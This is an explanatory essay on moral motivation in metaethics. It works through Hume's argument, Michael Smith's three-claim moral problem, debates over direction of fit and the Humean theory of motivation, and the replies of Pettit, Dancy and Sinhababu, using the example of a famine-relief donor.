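# Moral motivation: the Humean theory of motivation and Smith's moral problem

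## How can a moral belief move someone to act?

Moral motivation is the inclination people usually have to do what they judge to be right. Suppose a woman with a decent salary reads about a famine, thinks it over, and comes to believe she ought to give part of her pay to famine relief. A week earlier she had no wish to give this money away, but now she does want to, because she has changed her mind about what she ought to do. The desire may be weak, and she may still spend the money on a new boiler instead.

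The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes the basic phenomenon as a pair of regularities. First, someone who judges an act right ordinarily has some motivation to do it. Second, when the judgement changes, the motivation ordinarily changes with it. For example, if a donor who thought she ought to give money to famine relief decides that she ought to spend it on her mother's care instead, her motivation to give will ordinarily fade and she will become motivated to pay for the care. This description leaves open how strong the motivation is. It also assumes that the pattern is reliable. The philosopher David Copp doubted this in 1997, but most of the literature accepts the pattern, in line with common experience, and tries to explain it.

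This needs explaining because most beliefs do not move people to act on their own. The donor may also believe that an antibiotic cures a particular infection. If she thinks she has the infection and wants to get well, she will go to the pharmacy. If she is healthy, she can hold the same belief for decades without acting on it. The belief is about how to get well, and the desire to get well has to come from somewhere else. With famine relief, the desire seems to arrive with the belief. Perhaps moral beliefs have a power to motivate that beliefs about antibiotics lack, perhaps the donor's new state of mind is not really a belief, or perhaps she already had a relevant desire and the belief only gave her a way to act on it.

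### The terms of the debate

A moral judgement here means the state of mind of someone who sincerely holds that an act is right, wrong or required, whatever sort of state that is. Beliefs represent the world as being a certain way, so they can be true or false. Desires are neither true nor false, because they represent a way the world is to be. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit". "Desire" here covers any state that inclines a person towards something, so the donor can desire to give while wishing that she did not have to.

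Cognitivism is the view that moral judgements are beliefs. Non-cognitivists hold that they are desire-like attitudes rather than ordinary beliefs. Internalism is the view that moral judgement is necessarily connected with motivation, at least under stated conditions. Externalism is the view that this connection is contingent, though an externalist can accept that the donor's judgement moves her, and even that such judgements nearly always move people.

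Bernard Williams defended a separate thesis with a similar name, reasons internalism, which is about the reasons a person has. On this thesis, the donor has a reason to give only if rational reflection, starting from her existing motives, could lead her to want to give. If such reflection could not lead a man to want to give, then on Williams's view he has no reason to, even if he never makes a moral judgement. Someone could accept that the donor's judgement necessarily moves her but reject Williams's thesis, insisting that a famine gives everybody a reason to help, including the cold-hearted. Summaries sometimes confuse the two theses. Star comes close to doing so in the companion entry *Smith, Michael* when he credits Williams with giving internalism about judgement special prominence.

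The word "reason" is ambiguous. One kind of answer to why the donor set up a monthly payment is psychological. She wanted to give, and she believed the payment was a way of giving. Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, reserves the term "motivating reasons" for psychological states of this kind, which cause actions. Another kind of answer cites a normative reason, which counts in favour of the payment whether or not it moves anyone. Here, the normative reason is that people are starving and the money would feed some of them. Jonathan Dancy and others object that motivating reasons are considerations too, the ones a person has in mind as she acts. Smith replies that people sometimes act with no consideration in mind (his example is his own first hour after waking), so if every action has a motivating reason, it must be something present even then. Dancy's side could question whether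 every action has a motivating reason. On either view, what explains an act can differ from what justifies it, since the donor could act on a false belief about what justifies her act, or from sheer perversity.

### Hume's argument

The puzzle goes back to David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In section 2.3.3, Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and in section 3.1.1 he uses this claim against philosophers who derive moral distinctions from reason. Pigden reconstructs the argument premise by premise in *If Not Non-Cognitivism, Then What?*. A slightly shortened version follows.

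1. Reasoning concerns either relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or matters of fact, above all causes and effects.
2. Reasoning about ideas influences action only by way of beliefs about matters of fact. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will clear a debt.
3. Beliefs about causes and effects move nobody who is indifferent to both the cause and the effect. If the merchant no longer cares whether his business fails, learning what would save it will leave him where he is.
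4. So reason by itself moves nobody. It directs an impulse that has some other source.
5. Moral opinions do move people. They excite passions, and they produce or prevent actions.
6. So moral distinctions do not derive from reason.

Non-cognitivists go further. If reason is the faculty that forms beliefs, then a state that does not come from reason is not a belief, and the donor has not come to believe anything. Scholars dispute whether Hume drew this conclusion. Pigden thinks he did not, because Hume compared virtue and vice to colours and sounds, and nobody infers from Hume's account of colour that judgements about colour are not beliefs. Radcliffe (2006), in *Moral internalism and moral cognitivism in Hume's metaethics*, argues that Hume's philosophy of mind leaves room for moral judgements that are beliefs and also motivate.

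Step 5 is the argument's weak point, whoever the argument is attributed to. Hume writes that men are "often" governed by their duties, which does not support a conclusion about all moral opinions, because those that fail to motivate people might still be beliefs. Pigden therefore recasts the non-cognitivist version as an inference to the best explanation. Moral opinions often do something that beliefs never do, and the most likely explanation is that they are a different kind of thing from beliefs.

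A more serious difficulty is that step 5 conflicts with step 4 only if moral opinions move people without help from a desire they already had. Hume's evidence is that societies take great trouble to teach morality, which would be pointless if it had no influence on conduct. Pigden points out that government health warnings on cigarette packets would also be pointless if the information had no influence. The warnings influence smokers because smokers already want to avoid dying. Moral teaching might work in the same way, through a desire to do right that most children pick up along with the rules. Hume's evidence therefore fails to support step 5, though step 5 could still be true.

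### Three claims that seem to conflict

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith turned this old argument into a puzzle by replacing its two premises and conclusion with three claims, each of which he found hard to give up. In the first two, "φ" stands for any act.

1. *Objectivity.* Moral judgements of the form "It is right that I φ" express beliefs about an objective matter of fact, namely what it is right for the person judging to do.
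2. *Practicality.* If someone judges that it is right to φ then, other things being equal, she is motivated to φ.
3. *The Humean theory of motivation.* An agent is motivated to act in a certain way if and only if she has an appropriate desire and a means-end belief (a belief that the act would bring about what she desires), where belief and desire are what Hume called "distinct existences".

The donor's case makes each of the three claims attractive. If her brother says that charity begins at home, they will argue as if one of them is mistaken. If she says she ought to give but shows no inclination to do so when the chance comes, her friends will wonder whether she meant it. And the antibiotic example suggests that a belief moves someone to act only when combined with a desire. But Michael Smith, in a passage quoted in *What Mystery of Moral Experience?* (Benedict Smith, 2012), wrote that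 objectivity and practicality "pull in quite opposite directions from each other". If the donor has formed a belief, her new motivation is unexplained, but if she has acquired a desire, it is unclear what she and her brother are arguing about.

To get from this tension to an outright contradiction, read Practicality as a necessary truth and take out the words "other things being equal". Then:

1. The donor's judgement that she ought to give is a belief (from Objectivity).
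2. Necessarily, if she makes that judgement, she has some motivation to give (from Practicality, so read).
3. Necessarily, if she has some motivation to give, she has a suitable desire, either to give or to bring about something that giving would achieve (from the first half of the Humean theory).
4. So, necessarily, if she has that belief, she has a suitable desire.
5. Belief and desire are distinct existences, so she could have that belief and no suitable desire (from the second half of the Humean theory).

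Lines 4 and 5 cannot both be true. The conflict comes from the phrase "distinct existences" in line 5, which is also where Suikkanen (2024) locates it in *How to Dissolve the Moral Problem*. Hume denied that there are necessary connections between distinct things, which means that either could exist without the other. Without the phrase, the Humean theory claims only that motivation requires a desire and a means-end belief, which is compatible with lines 1 to 4. The belief that one ought to give might also be a desire (philosophers call such a supposed double state a "besire"), or it might be a state that nobody could be in without also having the desire.

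Line 5 is also slightly stronger than it looks. The contradiction requires that the donor could hold her moral belief while lacking every suitable desire at once. Even if she could hold the belief while lacking each of those desires taken singly, it would not follow that she could hold it while lacking them all together.

### What "other things being equal" leaves open

People who suffer from depression, apathy or addiction can still think that they ought to do something without having any motivation to do it. Smith therefore restated Practicality with a qualification that the derivation leaves out. Under what he called the practicality requirement, anyone who judges an act right in her circumstances is either motivated to do it there or practically irrational.

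Adding that condition to line 2 removes the contradiction. Line 4 now reads: necessarily, if the donor has the belief *and is practically rational*, she has a suitable desire. Line 5 still allows that she might have the belief without such a desire, but in those cases she is practically irrational. David Brink made this point in a 1997 symposium on the book, arguing that only a strong, unconditional internalism is inconsistent with the other two claims. According to Star, Smith rejected Brink's contention in his reply. Star thinks the project is interesting either way, because it would still be worth showing how the three claims fit together.

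Brink seems to be right about the logic, but the qualified version still needs an explanation of why holding a certain belief should make it *irrational* to lack a certain desire. The belief about the antibiotic has no such effect on someone who is indifferent to her health. Defining a practically rational person as one whose desires match her moral judgements does not help. Practicality would then be true by definition, but a similar definition could make beliefs about antibiotics practical too. Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, says that there are strictly two moral problems, and that one arises even before the Humean theory is introduced, because it is already hard to see why a belief about an objective fact should necessarily bring motivation with it.

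Strandberg also considers a quick solution, which is that people call a state of mind a moral judgement only when the matching motivation accompanies it. A woman is called a widow only if her spouse has died, even though the two were distinct people and either could have outlived the other. Similarly, a belief and a desire could be fully distinct even if the label "moral judgement" applied only when both were present. All three claims would then be true, leaving no problem to solve. Strandberg thinks, with good reason, that Smith cannot have had this in mind. A rule about labels might explain why moral judgements always come with motivation, but not why they do so *in rational people*. To explain that, something in the content of the judgement has to make the desire the rational one to have.

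### The answers, by the claim each rejects

Smith sorts the traditional theories by which of the three claims they reject. Non-cognitivists such as A. J. Ayer (1936) accept Practicality and the Humean theory, and so reject Objectivity. On their view, the donor's judgment that she ought to give was already a desire-like state, so it is no mystery that she began to want to give. But they have to explain what moral arguments are about.

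Externalists such as Philippa Foot (1972) accept Objectivity and the Humean theory but reject Practicality. On their view, the donor formed a belief, and it moved her to act because she also cared about something, perhaps the hungry or doing right. Someone who cared about neither could share her belief and not be moved to act, without being irrational.

Anti-Humeans about motivation, such as John McDowell (1978), keep Objectivity and Practicality and reject the Humean theory. They hold that a moral belief can move someone to act without a prior desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they explain cases where it doesn't as cognitive failures, in which the person has not fully grasped her situation.

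Smith keeps all three claims by treating moral beliefs as beliefs about what everyone would want if fully rational. J. L. Mackie's error theory (1977) rejects none of them either. Mackie agrees that moral judgements are beliefs about objective requirements, but holds that there are no such requirements, so the beliefs are false. He and Smith can therefore agree on what the donor's judgement is and disagree only about whether any such judgement is ever true.

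Suikkanen says this map has guided a generation of metaethicists. He also reports Smith's view that they keep disagreeing because each camp has to explain away a claim that seems more certain than the theory it is defending. The camps are not as clearly divided as the map suggests, though. Smith's 1994 book listed T. M. Scanlon with the externalists, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, based on a book Scanlon published in 1998, lists him with the anti-Humeans.

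### Are the three claims well stated?

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), thirty years on, Smith still regards the apparent inconsistency of the three claims as the central organising problem of metaethics. Alexander Miller and Seth Whittington had argued in 2023 that a different trio would serve better, because Smith's scheme has no clear place for Mackie. They proposed to keep the Humean theory but replace Objectivity with the claim that at least one moral judgement expresses a belief about an objective fact, is true, and is justified. They replaced Practicality with the conceptual truth that whoever *knows* that an act is right, and is practically rational, is motivated to do it, other things being equal.

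Smith grants, in a reply he later cites as "The Revised Moral Problem", that the new trio sorts the positions more finely. The non-cognitivist denies that the judgement is a belief, while the error theorist accepts that it is a belief but denies that it is true. The trio also allows for the view that some moral beliefs are true but none are justified. But he argues that a good statement of the problem should also show why philosophers hold their views, and that the new trio does this less well. Non-cognitivists came to deny that moral judgements are beliefs *because* they accepted Practicality and the Humean theory. A link between moral knowledge and motivation could hardly have led them to that denial, since they think there is no moral knowledge. This is convincing as history. The new trio also looks further from contradiction than the old one, because it qualifies the link between judgement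 and motive with knowledge, rationality and "other things being equal".

They also disagree about Mackie. Miller and Whittington read him as holding that moral practice is coherent but corresponds to nothing in reality, and they point out that he thought it worth keeping for the sake of social cooperation. Smith replies that a way of talking can be both useful and inconsistent. On Smith's reading, Mackie thinks that no reasons bind every rational agent regardless of her desires, and that this is a necessary truth anyone could discover by reflection. If so, moral talk is inconsistent because the content of moral beliefs conflicts with that necessary truth, not because of the three claims.

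Other faults in the wording are easier to fix. In 1994 Smith equated an act's being right with its being obligatory. He has since come to think that "right" is better understood as "permissible", and mentions complications that he then sets aside. One is that the donor may judge it permissible to spend her money on the opera without having any inclination to go, and there is nothing odd about that. Practicality is therefore plausible only for judgements about what one ought to do.

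The word "objective" is stronger than the derivation requires, since line 1 uses only the claim that moral judgements are beliefs. Smith wants the word to exclude relativism too, such as the view Gilbert Harman put forward in 1975. According to Harman, to say that the donor has an obligation to give implies that giving accords with cooperative intentions that she shares with the speaker, or is committed to sharing. If so, a true judgement about her obligation already guarantees something about her motives, or at least her commitments, and her wish to give is much less surprising. Excluding relativism therefore matters to the demand for an explanation of that wish.

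The Humean theory, by contrast, may be too weak as Smith words it, because a belief and a desire can be distinct even if one causes the other. Pigden observes that the wording allows a belief to produce a new desire without the help of an earlier one, so long as the new desire then combines with a means-end belief to produce the action. Some philosophers whom everyone counts as anti-Humeans hold almost exactly this view. Hume's argument has to exclude it, so Pigden adds that beliefs can produce new desires only by pointing out the means to something already desired. Whether action always requires a desire is therefore a separate question from whether a belief can produce a desire on its own.

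Benedict Smith raises a more radical doubt, about the whole vocabulary of belief and desire. He denies that the puzzle is part of ordinary moral experience. A father who believes that his daughter is playing the violin in the school concert, and wants to hear her, does not feel two separate states. On his account, the puzzle appears only once a theorist divides moral experience into two mutually exclusive kinds of attitude. This fairly describes how the puzzle arises but does not remove it, since the Humean theory requires only that belief and desire *could* occur apart, however they feel when they occur together.

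Suikkanen questions what belief is instead. Suppose that to believe something is to have a bundle of dispositions, such as to assert it, to be surprised if it turns out false, and to rely on it in one's plans. Someone might have most of the dispositions that go with "I ought to give" but lack the disposition to act on it. If "believe" is a vague word, Suikkanen suggests, there may be no answer to whether she believes it, and many of the questions that divide metaethicists may have no answer for the same reason. This might well be true of borderline cases, but the donor is not one. She says that she ought to give, argues for it, plans around it and wants to do it, and vagueness about other cases does not explain how she came to want it.

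## The case for the Humean theory of motivation

The antibiotic example suggests that a belief cannot motivate anyone without a desire, but it cannot rule out an exception for the belief that one ought to give to famine relief. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Smith (1987) gave an argument that would cover every belief, and he repeated it in *The Moral Problem*.

The argument concerns motivating reasons, in Smith's sense of the psychological states that explain why someone acts. He distinguishes two principles about them.

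1. *The strong principle.* At a given time, a state R is an agent's motivating reason to φ if and only if, for some ψ, R consists of her desire to ψ and her belief that she would ψ by φ-ing, appropriately related.
2. *The weak principle.* At a given time, an agent has a motivating reason to φ only if, for some ψ, she desires to ψ and believes that she would ψ by φ-ing.

Let φ-ing be setting up a monthly payment and ψ-ing be helping to feed people in the famine. On the strong principle, the donor's motivating reason is her wish to help feed them together with her belief that the payment would do so. The weak principle requires only that she has this wish and this belief whenever she has a motivating reason to set up the payment. Her reason could still be something else, such as her belief that she ought to give, with the wish merely accompanying it.

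Some anti-Humeans accept the weak principle. Thomas Nagel held in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that a desire underlies every intentional act, but that people arrive at some of these desires by deliberation, without basing them on an earlier desire. The weak principle therefore does not separate the two camps, and Smith takes the strong one to define the Humean theory. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, takes "appropriately related" to require that the agent put the desire and the belief together. A man may want to see his cousin, believe that the Tuesday train stops in his cousin's town, and take that train to work for years without connecting the desire with the belief.

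### From having a goal to having a desire

Smith's argument for the strong principle has three steps.

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire.

If all three are true, every motivating reason consists partly of a desire. Smith (2004), in *On Humeans, Anti-Humeans, and Motivation*, calls the first step a commonplace. Suppose someone asks the donor why she rang her bank. If a muscle spasm made her thumb hit the key, the call had a cause, but she had no reason for making it. An answer that gives her reason has to state her goal, which was for people in the famine to eat.

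The second step uses the idea of direction of fit, which philosophers usually trace to a story Elizabeth Anscombe told in 1957. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list has butter on it, the mistake is in his shopping. If he buys margarine and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. The donor's goal is like the shopping list. If people are still hungry, her goal isn't mistaken, and the world needs to change to match it.

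The third step uses "desire" broadly, for any state of this kind. The donor's goal alone does not lead her to phone, since she could also pursue it by marching on parliament. Her beliefs about what each action would achieve determine which she chooses, so the strong principle pairs the desire with a means-end belief.

Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, argues that a belief is the wrong kind of state to supply the goal as well. When the donor finds that the world does not match one of her beliefs, she has grounds for changing the belief, but when she finds that it does not match her goal, she has grounds for changing the world.

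### Why a desire need not be a feeling

If desires were feelings, the third step would be false, because the donor may feel only boredom while filling in the bank's form. Hume, who thought of desires as passions, attributed such cases to "calm" passions, which cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for operations of reason. This saves the view that a desire can always be felt, but only by allowing feelings that hardly anyone notices.

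Smith drops the requirement that desires involve feeling altogether. One of his reasons is that people can be wrong about what they want, which would be odd if a desire were a sensation. He imagines a man who goes out of his way every morning to buy his newspaper at a stand with mirrors behind the counter, although stands on his usual route sell the same paper at the same price. The man would sincerely deny that he goes there to look at himself, but he would stop going if the owner took the mirrors down. The natural conclusion is that he wants to see his reflection and does not know it.

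Desires also persist when the person who has them doesn't feel them. Even while he is asleep or doing his accounts, a father wants his children to do well. And desires have contents, as beliefs do. The content of the donor's desire is *that people in the famine eat*, whereas an itch or a pang has no such content.

On Smith's view, then, to desire something is to have a set of dispositions. If the donor wants a certain village to have food, she will tend to send money if she believes money would get food there, to sign a petition if she believes that would help, and to ask questions if she has no idea what would. Feelings often accompany these dispositions and are compatible with the account. Smith now gives feelings a larger role by counting a disposition to be pleased when one imagines the thing desired as part of an intrinsic desire.

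By treating desires as dispositions, he can replace Anscombe's metaphor with a definition. Roughly, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not-p. A desire that p tends to survive such a perception and disposes her to make p true. Let p be "the village has food". In March the charity tells the donor that supplies have arrived, so she believes that p, and she also desires that p. In April she sees film of an empty granary. Her belief that p goes, but her desire that p stays and leads her to phone again.

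### Does the definition work?

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, call Smith's definition an admirable attempt to get beyond the metaphor, but argue that it fails. They object to its use of the perception that not-p. To perceive *that* the road is wet, a driver has to believe that it is wet, so a definition that relied on this kind of perception would use belief to explain what belief is. Smith's phrase "with the content that" avoids this circularity, because a driver can see what looks like water on a hot road without believing that any water is there. But the definition then gives the wrong result, because an experienced driver who sees the shimmer has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry.

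Other beliefs are just as stubborn. Nicole admits that the problem of evil makes it look as though God does not exist, but she remains sure that God exists. No appearance to the contrary will shake Jim's conviction that 2 + 2 = 4. It is unclear why these states count as beliefs on Smith's definition. Some desires, however, disappear too easily to fit his definition of desire. Sue wants the 49ers, an American football team, to win only while they are ahead, and she loses that desire as she watches them fall behind.

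Smith had suggested that for awkward desires one might look at betting behaviour, such as a willingness to buy tickets in a lottery that offers p as a prize. Sobel and Copp reply that no lottery could give Sue what she wants, because she wants the 49ers to beat their opponents in a real contest, not to be awarded a win.

Sobel and Copp also consider repairs to Smith's definition. One requires that the person take the perception as evidence against p, but to take something as evidence is already to have a belief, so the definition is circular again. Another leaves open what kind of state has the content that not-p. The definition then no longer picks out only beliefs, since a settled contentment with never having seen Paris would tend to drive out a *desire* to see Paris. A third makes the difference a matter of norms, so that beliefs *ought* to give way to the facts and desires need not.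 Sobel and Copp think this gets the order of explanation backwards. Beliefs answer to the facts because of what sort of state they are, just as murder is wrong because of what sort of killing it is.

Lloyd Humberstone, who had discussed the definition in 1992, did not think circularity was the worry, because he did not read Smith as analysing the concept of belief. (Sobel and Copp do, since Smith presents his account as an answer to the question of what a desire is.) Humberstone's own account relies on background intentions. Someone who believes that p intends not to believe it if it is false, while someone who desires that p intends that p be so, given that she wants it. This handles the stubborn beliefs better, because Nicole presumably intends not to believe in God if there is no God. But it explains belief and desire through a third attitude, and it is hard to credit a dog or a baby with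 intentions about its own beliefs.

These objections bear on the second and third steps of Smith's argument, which both depend on the notion of a state that the world must fit. But Sobel and Copp allow that beliefs and desires may differ in their overall roles, for example in what people infer from them, and a footnote in Smith's book already conceded that direction of fit was only part of the account. Their cases also don't challenge the half of his definition that concerns dispositions to bring something about. Sue's desire is fickle, but while it lasts it disposes her to cheer the team on, whereas Nicole's certainty that God exists does not dispose her to bring it about that God exists. For his argument, Smith could perhaps say that to have a goal is to be disposed to bring something about, and that to be so disposed is to desire.

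This simpler argument no longer rules out that a belief could also be a desire. If "desire" applies to whatever disposes a person to bring something about, an anti-Humean can claim that the belief that one ought to give is itself a disposition to give, and so both a belief and a desire (a besire). Smith replied that no state could have both directions of fit. An objection in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare is that the contents differ, because the belief is that one *ought* to give and the desire is to give.

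Mary Coleman objects that no single conception of direction of fit meets all of Smith's needs at the various stages of his argument. Smith's own wording gives some evidence that his conception shifts. In *Reason and Desire*, a mismatch gives a person *grounds* for changing her belief or for changing the world, which is a claim about what she should do. In *The Moral Problem*, the difference lies in what beliefs and desires *tend* to do. The claim about grounds fits the second step well, since a goal seems to be a standard that the world may fail to meet. But explaining an action causally requires the claim about tendencies. Smith therefore needs an argument that anything that is a goal in the first sense is a desire in the second.

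George Schueler's objection, developed in *Desire* (1995), is about the word "desire". *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (Sinhababu 2009) presents this general line of attack as a charge of equivocation. On a weak reading, a desire is any state that can cause action together with a means-end belief, and the Humean theory is true, but close to true by definition. On a stronger and more ordinary reading, a desire is something like a yearning or a liking, and the theory is interesting but false. The donor might correctly say, "I didn't want to give the money, I wanted a new boiler, but I thought I ought to." Anti-Humeans suspect that the theory seems obvious because of the weak reading and important because of the strong one.

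This seems to be a fair complaint about Smith's argument. His dispositional account is a little richer than the weak reading because it says how desires respond to contrary perceptions, but Sobel and Copp undermine that part. A Humean who wants a substantial theory has to say more about what desires are like, so that whether the donor had one is an open question.

### The reasons people act on and the states that move them

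Dancy disagrees with the first step because he thinks motivating reasons are considerations, not states of mind. If asked for her reason, the donor will talk about the famine, not about having a desire and a belief. If Smith is right that her reason consists of those two states, it is strange that she never mentions them and probably never thought about them.

Smith and Philip Pettit offered an answer to this worry in "Backgrounding Desire" (1990), before Dancy pressed it. They argue that a desire can explain an act without figuring in the agent's deliberation. When the donor weighs up what to do, the foreground contains the fact (or what she takes to be the fact) that people are starving and that her payment would feed some of them. Her desire that they eat is in the background and explains why that fact moves her, but she does not consider the desire itself.

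Sometimes a desire does come to the foreground. A man in a long meeting notices that his craving for a cigarette is ruining his concentration, and he goes outside to be rid of it. He treats the craving as one of the facts he has to deal with, and a pill that removed it would serve him just as well. But a pill that stopped the donor wanting to feed people would leave the famine as bad as before, and she would be horrified to be offered it as a solution. The complaint rests on the mistaken assumption that if a desire moves her, she must be acting *in order to* satisfy a desire. The Humean theory does not imply this, which would make all action faintly self-absorbed.

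In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, his 2024 reassessment, Smith concedes that these foregrounded considerations are in a sense motivating. He treats this as an addendum to his view, because they motivate only through their relation to background desires and beliefs. His point about people who act with no consideration in mind also applies to creatures that cannot deliberate. He does not concede that the consideration has to strike the agent as a good reason. A perverse person might break a neighbour's greenhouse because it will ruin the man's morning, while recognising that this counts against doing it. Smith uses Michael Stocker's word for such considerations, saying that they "dyjustify" the act.

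Part of this dispute is over what to call a "reason", and neither usage is much better than the other. If the charity is a fraud, the donor's payment feeds nobody, and it is awkward to explain her act by the fact that it would feed people. Dancy accepts that something false can explain an act. Smith can say that her *belief* that it would feed people explains it, which sounds better. This supports mentioning beliefs, but it doesn't show that a desire must also be present. Dancy could agree that some mental state lies behind every act and still ask why it must include a desire. The backgrounding reply removes a bad objection to the Humean theory but doesn't answer that question.

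### Could a belief produce the desire?

Pettit, who later became Smith's co-author, was one of his first critics. He wrote in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith's paper was valuable in clarifying the debate but missed the central issue, and that its arguments would not settle that issue in the Humeans' favour. The three steps show, at most, that a desire is present whenever someone acts for a reason, not that the desire is independent of the person's beliefs. Suppose that nobody could believe she ought to give without wanting to give. The donor's motivating reason would then include a desire, as the strong principle requires, but an anti-Humean could still say that the desire came with her moral belief.

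Smith answers in *Reason and Desire* by separating what motivates a desire from what rationally explains it. He begins with a case that involves only beliefs. A woman believes that if the trains are on strike then her sister will be late, and that the trains are on strike. She concludes that her sister will be late. The first two beliefs rationally explain the third, but nobody would call them her *motives* for believing it. People call a belief motivated when they suspect wishful thinking.

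Some rationalists hold that reason also has rules that lead directly from beliefs to desires. One such rule might be that anyone who believes she could help another person get something he wants ought to want to help. If the donor is rational in this sense, her beliefs about hungry people will give rise to a desire to help them. Smith allows that this may be possible. He insists only that the beliefs would explain her new desire without being her motive for having it, since a motive embodies a goal and beliefs cannot. When she rings the bank, her motivating reason is the new desire together with a means-end belief. Smith concludes that Nagel and Christine Korsgaard, who both argued that beliefs can be motives, misdescribed their own position. They should have claimed that beliefs can rationally explain desires, which is compatible with the Humean theory as Smith defines it.

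This defence of the strong principle works if one accepts what Smith says about goals, but it also gives Pettit most of what he wanted. As Pigden observed, Smith's wording of the Humean theory allows a belief to produce a desire by itself, so the strong principle is compatible with the view that a moral belief changed what the donor wanted. This suits Smith, because his own solution to the moral problem depends on beliefs that produce desires in this way. However, his version of the theory does not explain why beliefs are inert, which some readers may expect a Humean theory to do.

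The reply also leaves out the claim that belief and desire are distinct existences. The contradiction in the moral problem depends on this claim, which is not part of any of the three steps. Humeans usually support it by pointing out that two people with the same beliefs may act very differently because they want different things. This is obviously true for beliefs about trains and antibiotics, but Humeans and their opponents disagree about whether it is true for the belief that one ought to give, so the Humean cannot simply generalise from those cases.

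### Sinhababu's two principles

Neil Sinhababu's version of the theory closes the gap that Pettit found. He defends two principles, which he calls the Desire-Belief Theory of Action and "Desire Out? Desire In!".

1. *Action.* Nobody acts without a desire, and action requires no mental states other than a desire and a means-end belief.
2. *Reasoning.* A change in someone's desires can be the conclusion of her reasoning only if a desire was among the premises.

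The action principle is close to Smith's strong principle but less strict about belief. The strong principle requires that a man who wants to move his hand, and moves it, also believe that by moving his hand he would move his hand. In his dissertation, Sinhababu remarks that nothing in the experience of moving one's hand suggests that such a trivial belief plays any part, and he words his principle so that Humeans can disagree about it.

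The reasoning principle has no counterpart in Smith. Under this principle, the donor can reason from a desire that people eat, and a belief that a payment would feed them, to a desire to make the payment. She cannot reach that desire by reasoning from beliefs alone, whether they are about hunger, duty or what a rational person would want. The principle restricts only reasoning, so it allows that a bang on the head, a new drug or falling in love might give someone desires unrelated to her earlier ones.

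Together the two principles imply that a belief can neither cause an action by itself nor lead to one through reasoning from other beliefs. Sinhababu puts this in symbols. Let Bx mean that x is a belief, Cx that x can cause action by itself, and Rx that x can cause action through reasoning whose other premises are all beliefs. Then:

(∀x)(Bx → ¬(Cx ∨ Rx))

The strong principle rules out only the first possibility, Cx. Once the second is ruled out too, the theory conflicts with the combination of cognitivism and internalism. If the donor's moral judgement is a belief, then it moves her only because of something she already wanted, and a person without any such desire could share the belief and not be moved to act. This blocks Smith's way of keeping all three claims, and Sinhababu suggests that one might accuse Smith of having set up a defective version of the problem and then exploited the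 defect to solve it. He also thinks the stronger theory is truer to Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions. If reasoning could create desires from beliefs alone, it could create new desires to oppose the old ones, and so would not be their slave.

A still stronger version of the Humean theory says that all motivation comes from desires that rationality does not require anyone to have. Ralph Wedgwood discusses a version with a clause like this. Sinhababu sensibly leaves it out, because it would make a psychological theory depend on what the norms of rationality are. If reason turned out to require everyone to want pleasure, the clause would commit Humeans to denying that the desire for pleasure ever motivates anyone.

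Some Humeans hold that the theory is a conceptual truth about all possible agents. Sinhababu claims only that it is true of human beings and the actions they are psychologically capable of, and he believes there could be creatures of whom it is false. The moral problem still arises under this weaker claim, because internalists usually say that moral judgement necessarily motivates, and whatever is necessary is true of human beings too. So if human beliefs cannot produce motivation without a desire, human moral judgements cannot be both beliefs and necessarily motivating.

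It also changes what counts as evidence. Smith's argument rests on what it *means* to have a goal, so no observation of donors could refute it. Sinhababu argues that the Humean theory is the best explanation of what people do and feel, which means a better explanation could replace it. To make the theory more definite, he describes several features of human desire beyond its tendency to cause action.

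- Desires bring pleasure when the thing wanted comes to seem more likely, or when the person pictures it vividly, and displeasure in the opposite cases.
- They direct attention. A hungry man who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie and not the grain of the table.
- They come in two "flavours". Positive desires lead to delight or disappointment, and aversions lead to relief or anxiety.
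- Vivid images strengthen them.

The last of these comes from Hume, who illustrated it with a story about Athens. Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greek states while they were gathered in a nearby port. The Athenians told him to explain it only to Aristides, whose judgement they trusted. Aristides reported that the plan was hugely advantageous and terribly unjust, and the Athenians rejected it unanimously. Hume thought the vote was weaker evidence of their love of justice than one historian had claimed, because they had heard only the general word "advantage". If they had been able to picture the burning fleet and the undefended coasts, they might well have approved the plan.

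This richer account lets Sinhababu answer Schueler's charge that it is trivial to say the donor had a desire, because a desire in this sense should also affect her feelings and attention. Suppose her new wish to give came from an old aversion to people's suffering. Then the newspaper report should have upset her and held her attention when she meant to turn to the crossword, and photographs should have strengthened her wish to give more than a table of figures would. When the payment went through, she should have felt relief more than delight. If she had none of these reactions, and her wish to give appeared only once she had calmly worked out that she ought to, the Humean explanation would look forced.

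The test is harder to run than it sounds. Anti-Humeans can say that the donor's moral belief gave her an ordinary desire, and that satisfying it brought ordinary relief, so her feelings after her change of mind fit both theories. Only what happened before the change could distinguish them. But if Humeans may credit people with whatever earlier desire the case requires, nothing will ever count against their theory. The richer account limits this freedom, because the aversion that explains the donor's payment should also show up elsewhere in her life, for instance when a friend goes hungry. It does not remove the freedom entirely, since a desire can have no noticeable effect for years until something triggers it.

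Sinhababu also appeals to simplicity. If desires and means-end beliefs can explain every case, there is no need to suppose that human beings can be motivated in a second way. *Humean Moral Motivation* (2013), a book chapter, adds an argument from evolution. Other primates sometimes help members of their own species, and human beings share ancestors with them. An account of human moral action should therefore explain how it could have evolved from this simpler kind of helping, and desires and beliefs seem enough to explain that. The chapter also applies a version of Morgan's Canon, a rule of parsimony from the study of animal minds, under which one should credit a creature with a special mechanism only if nothing else could cause the behaviour.

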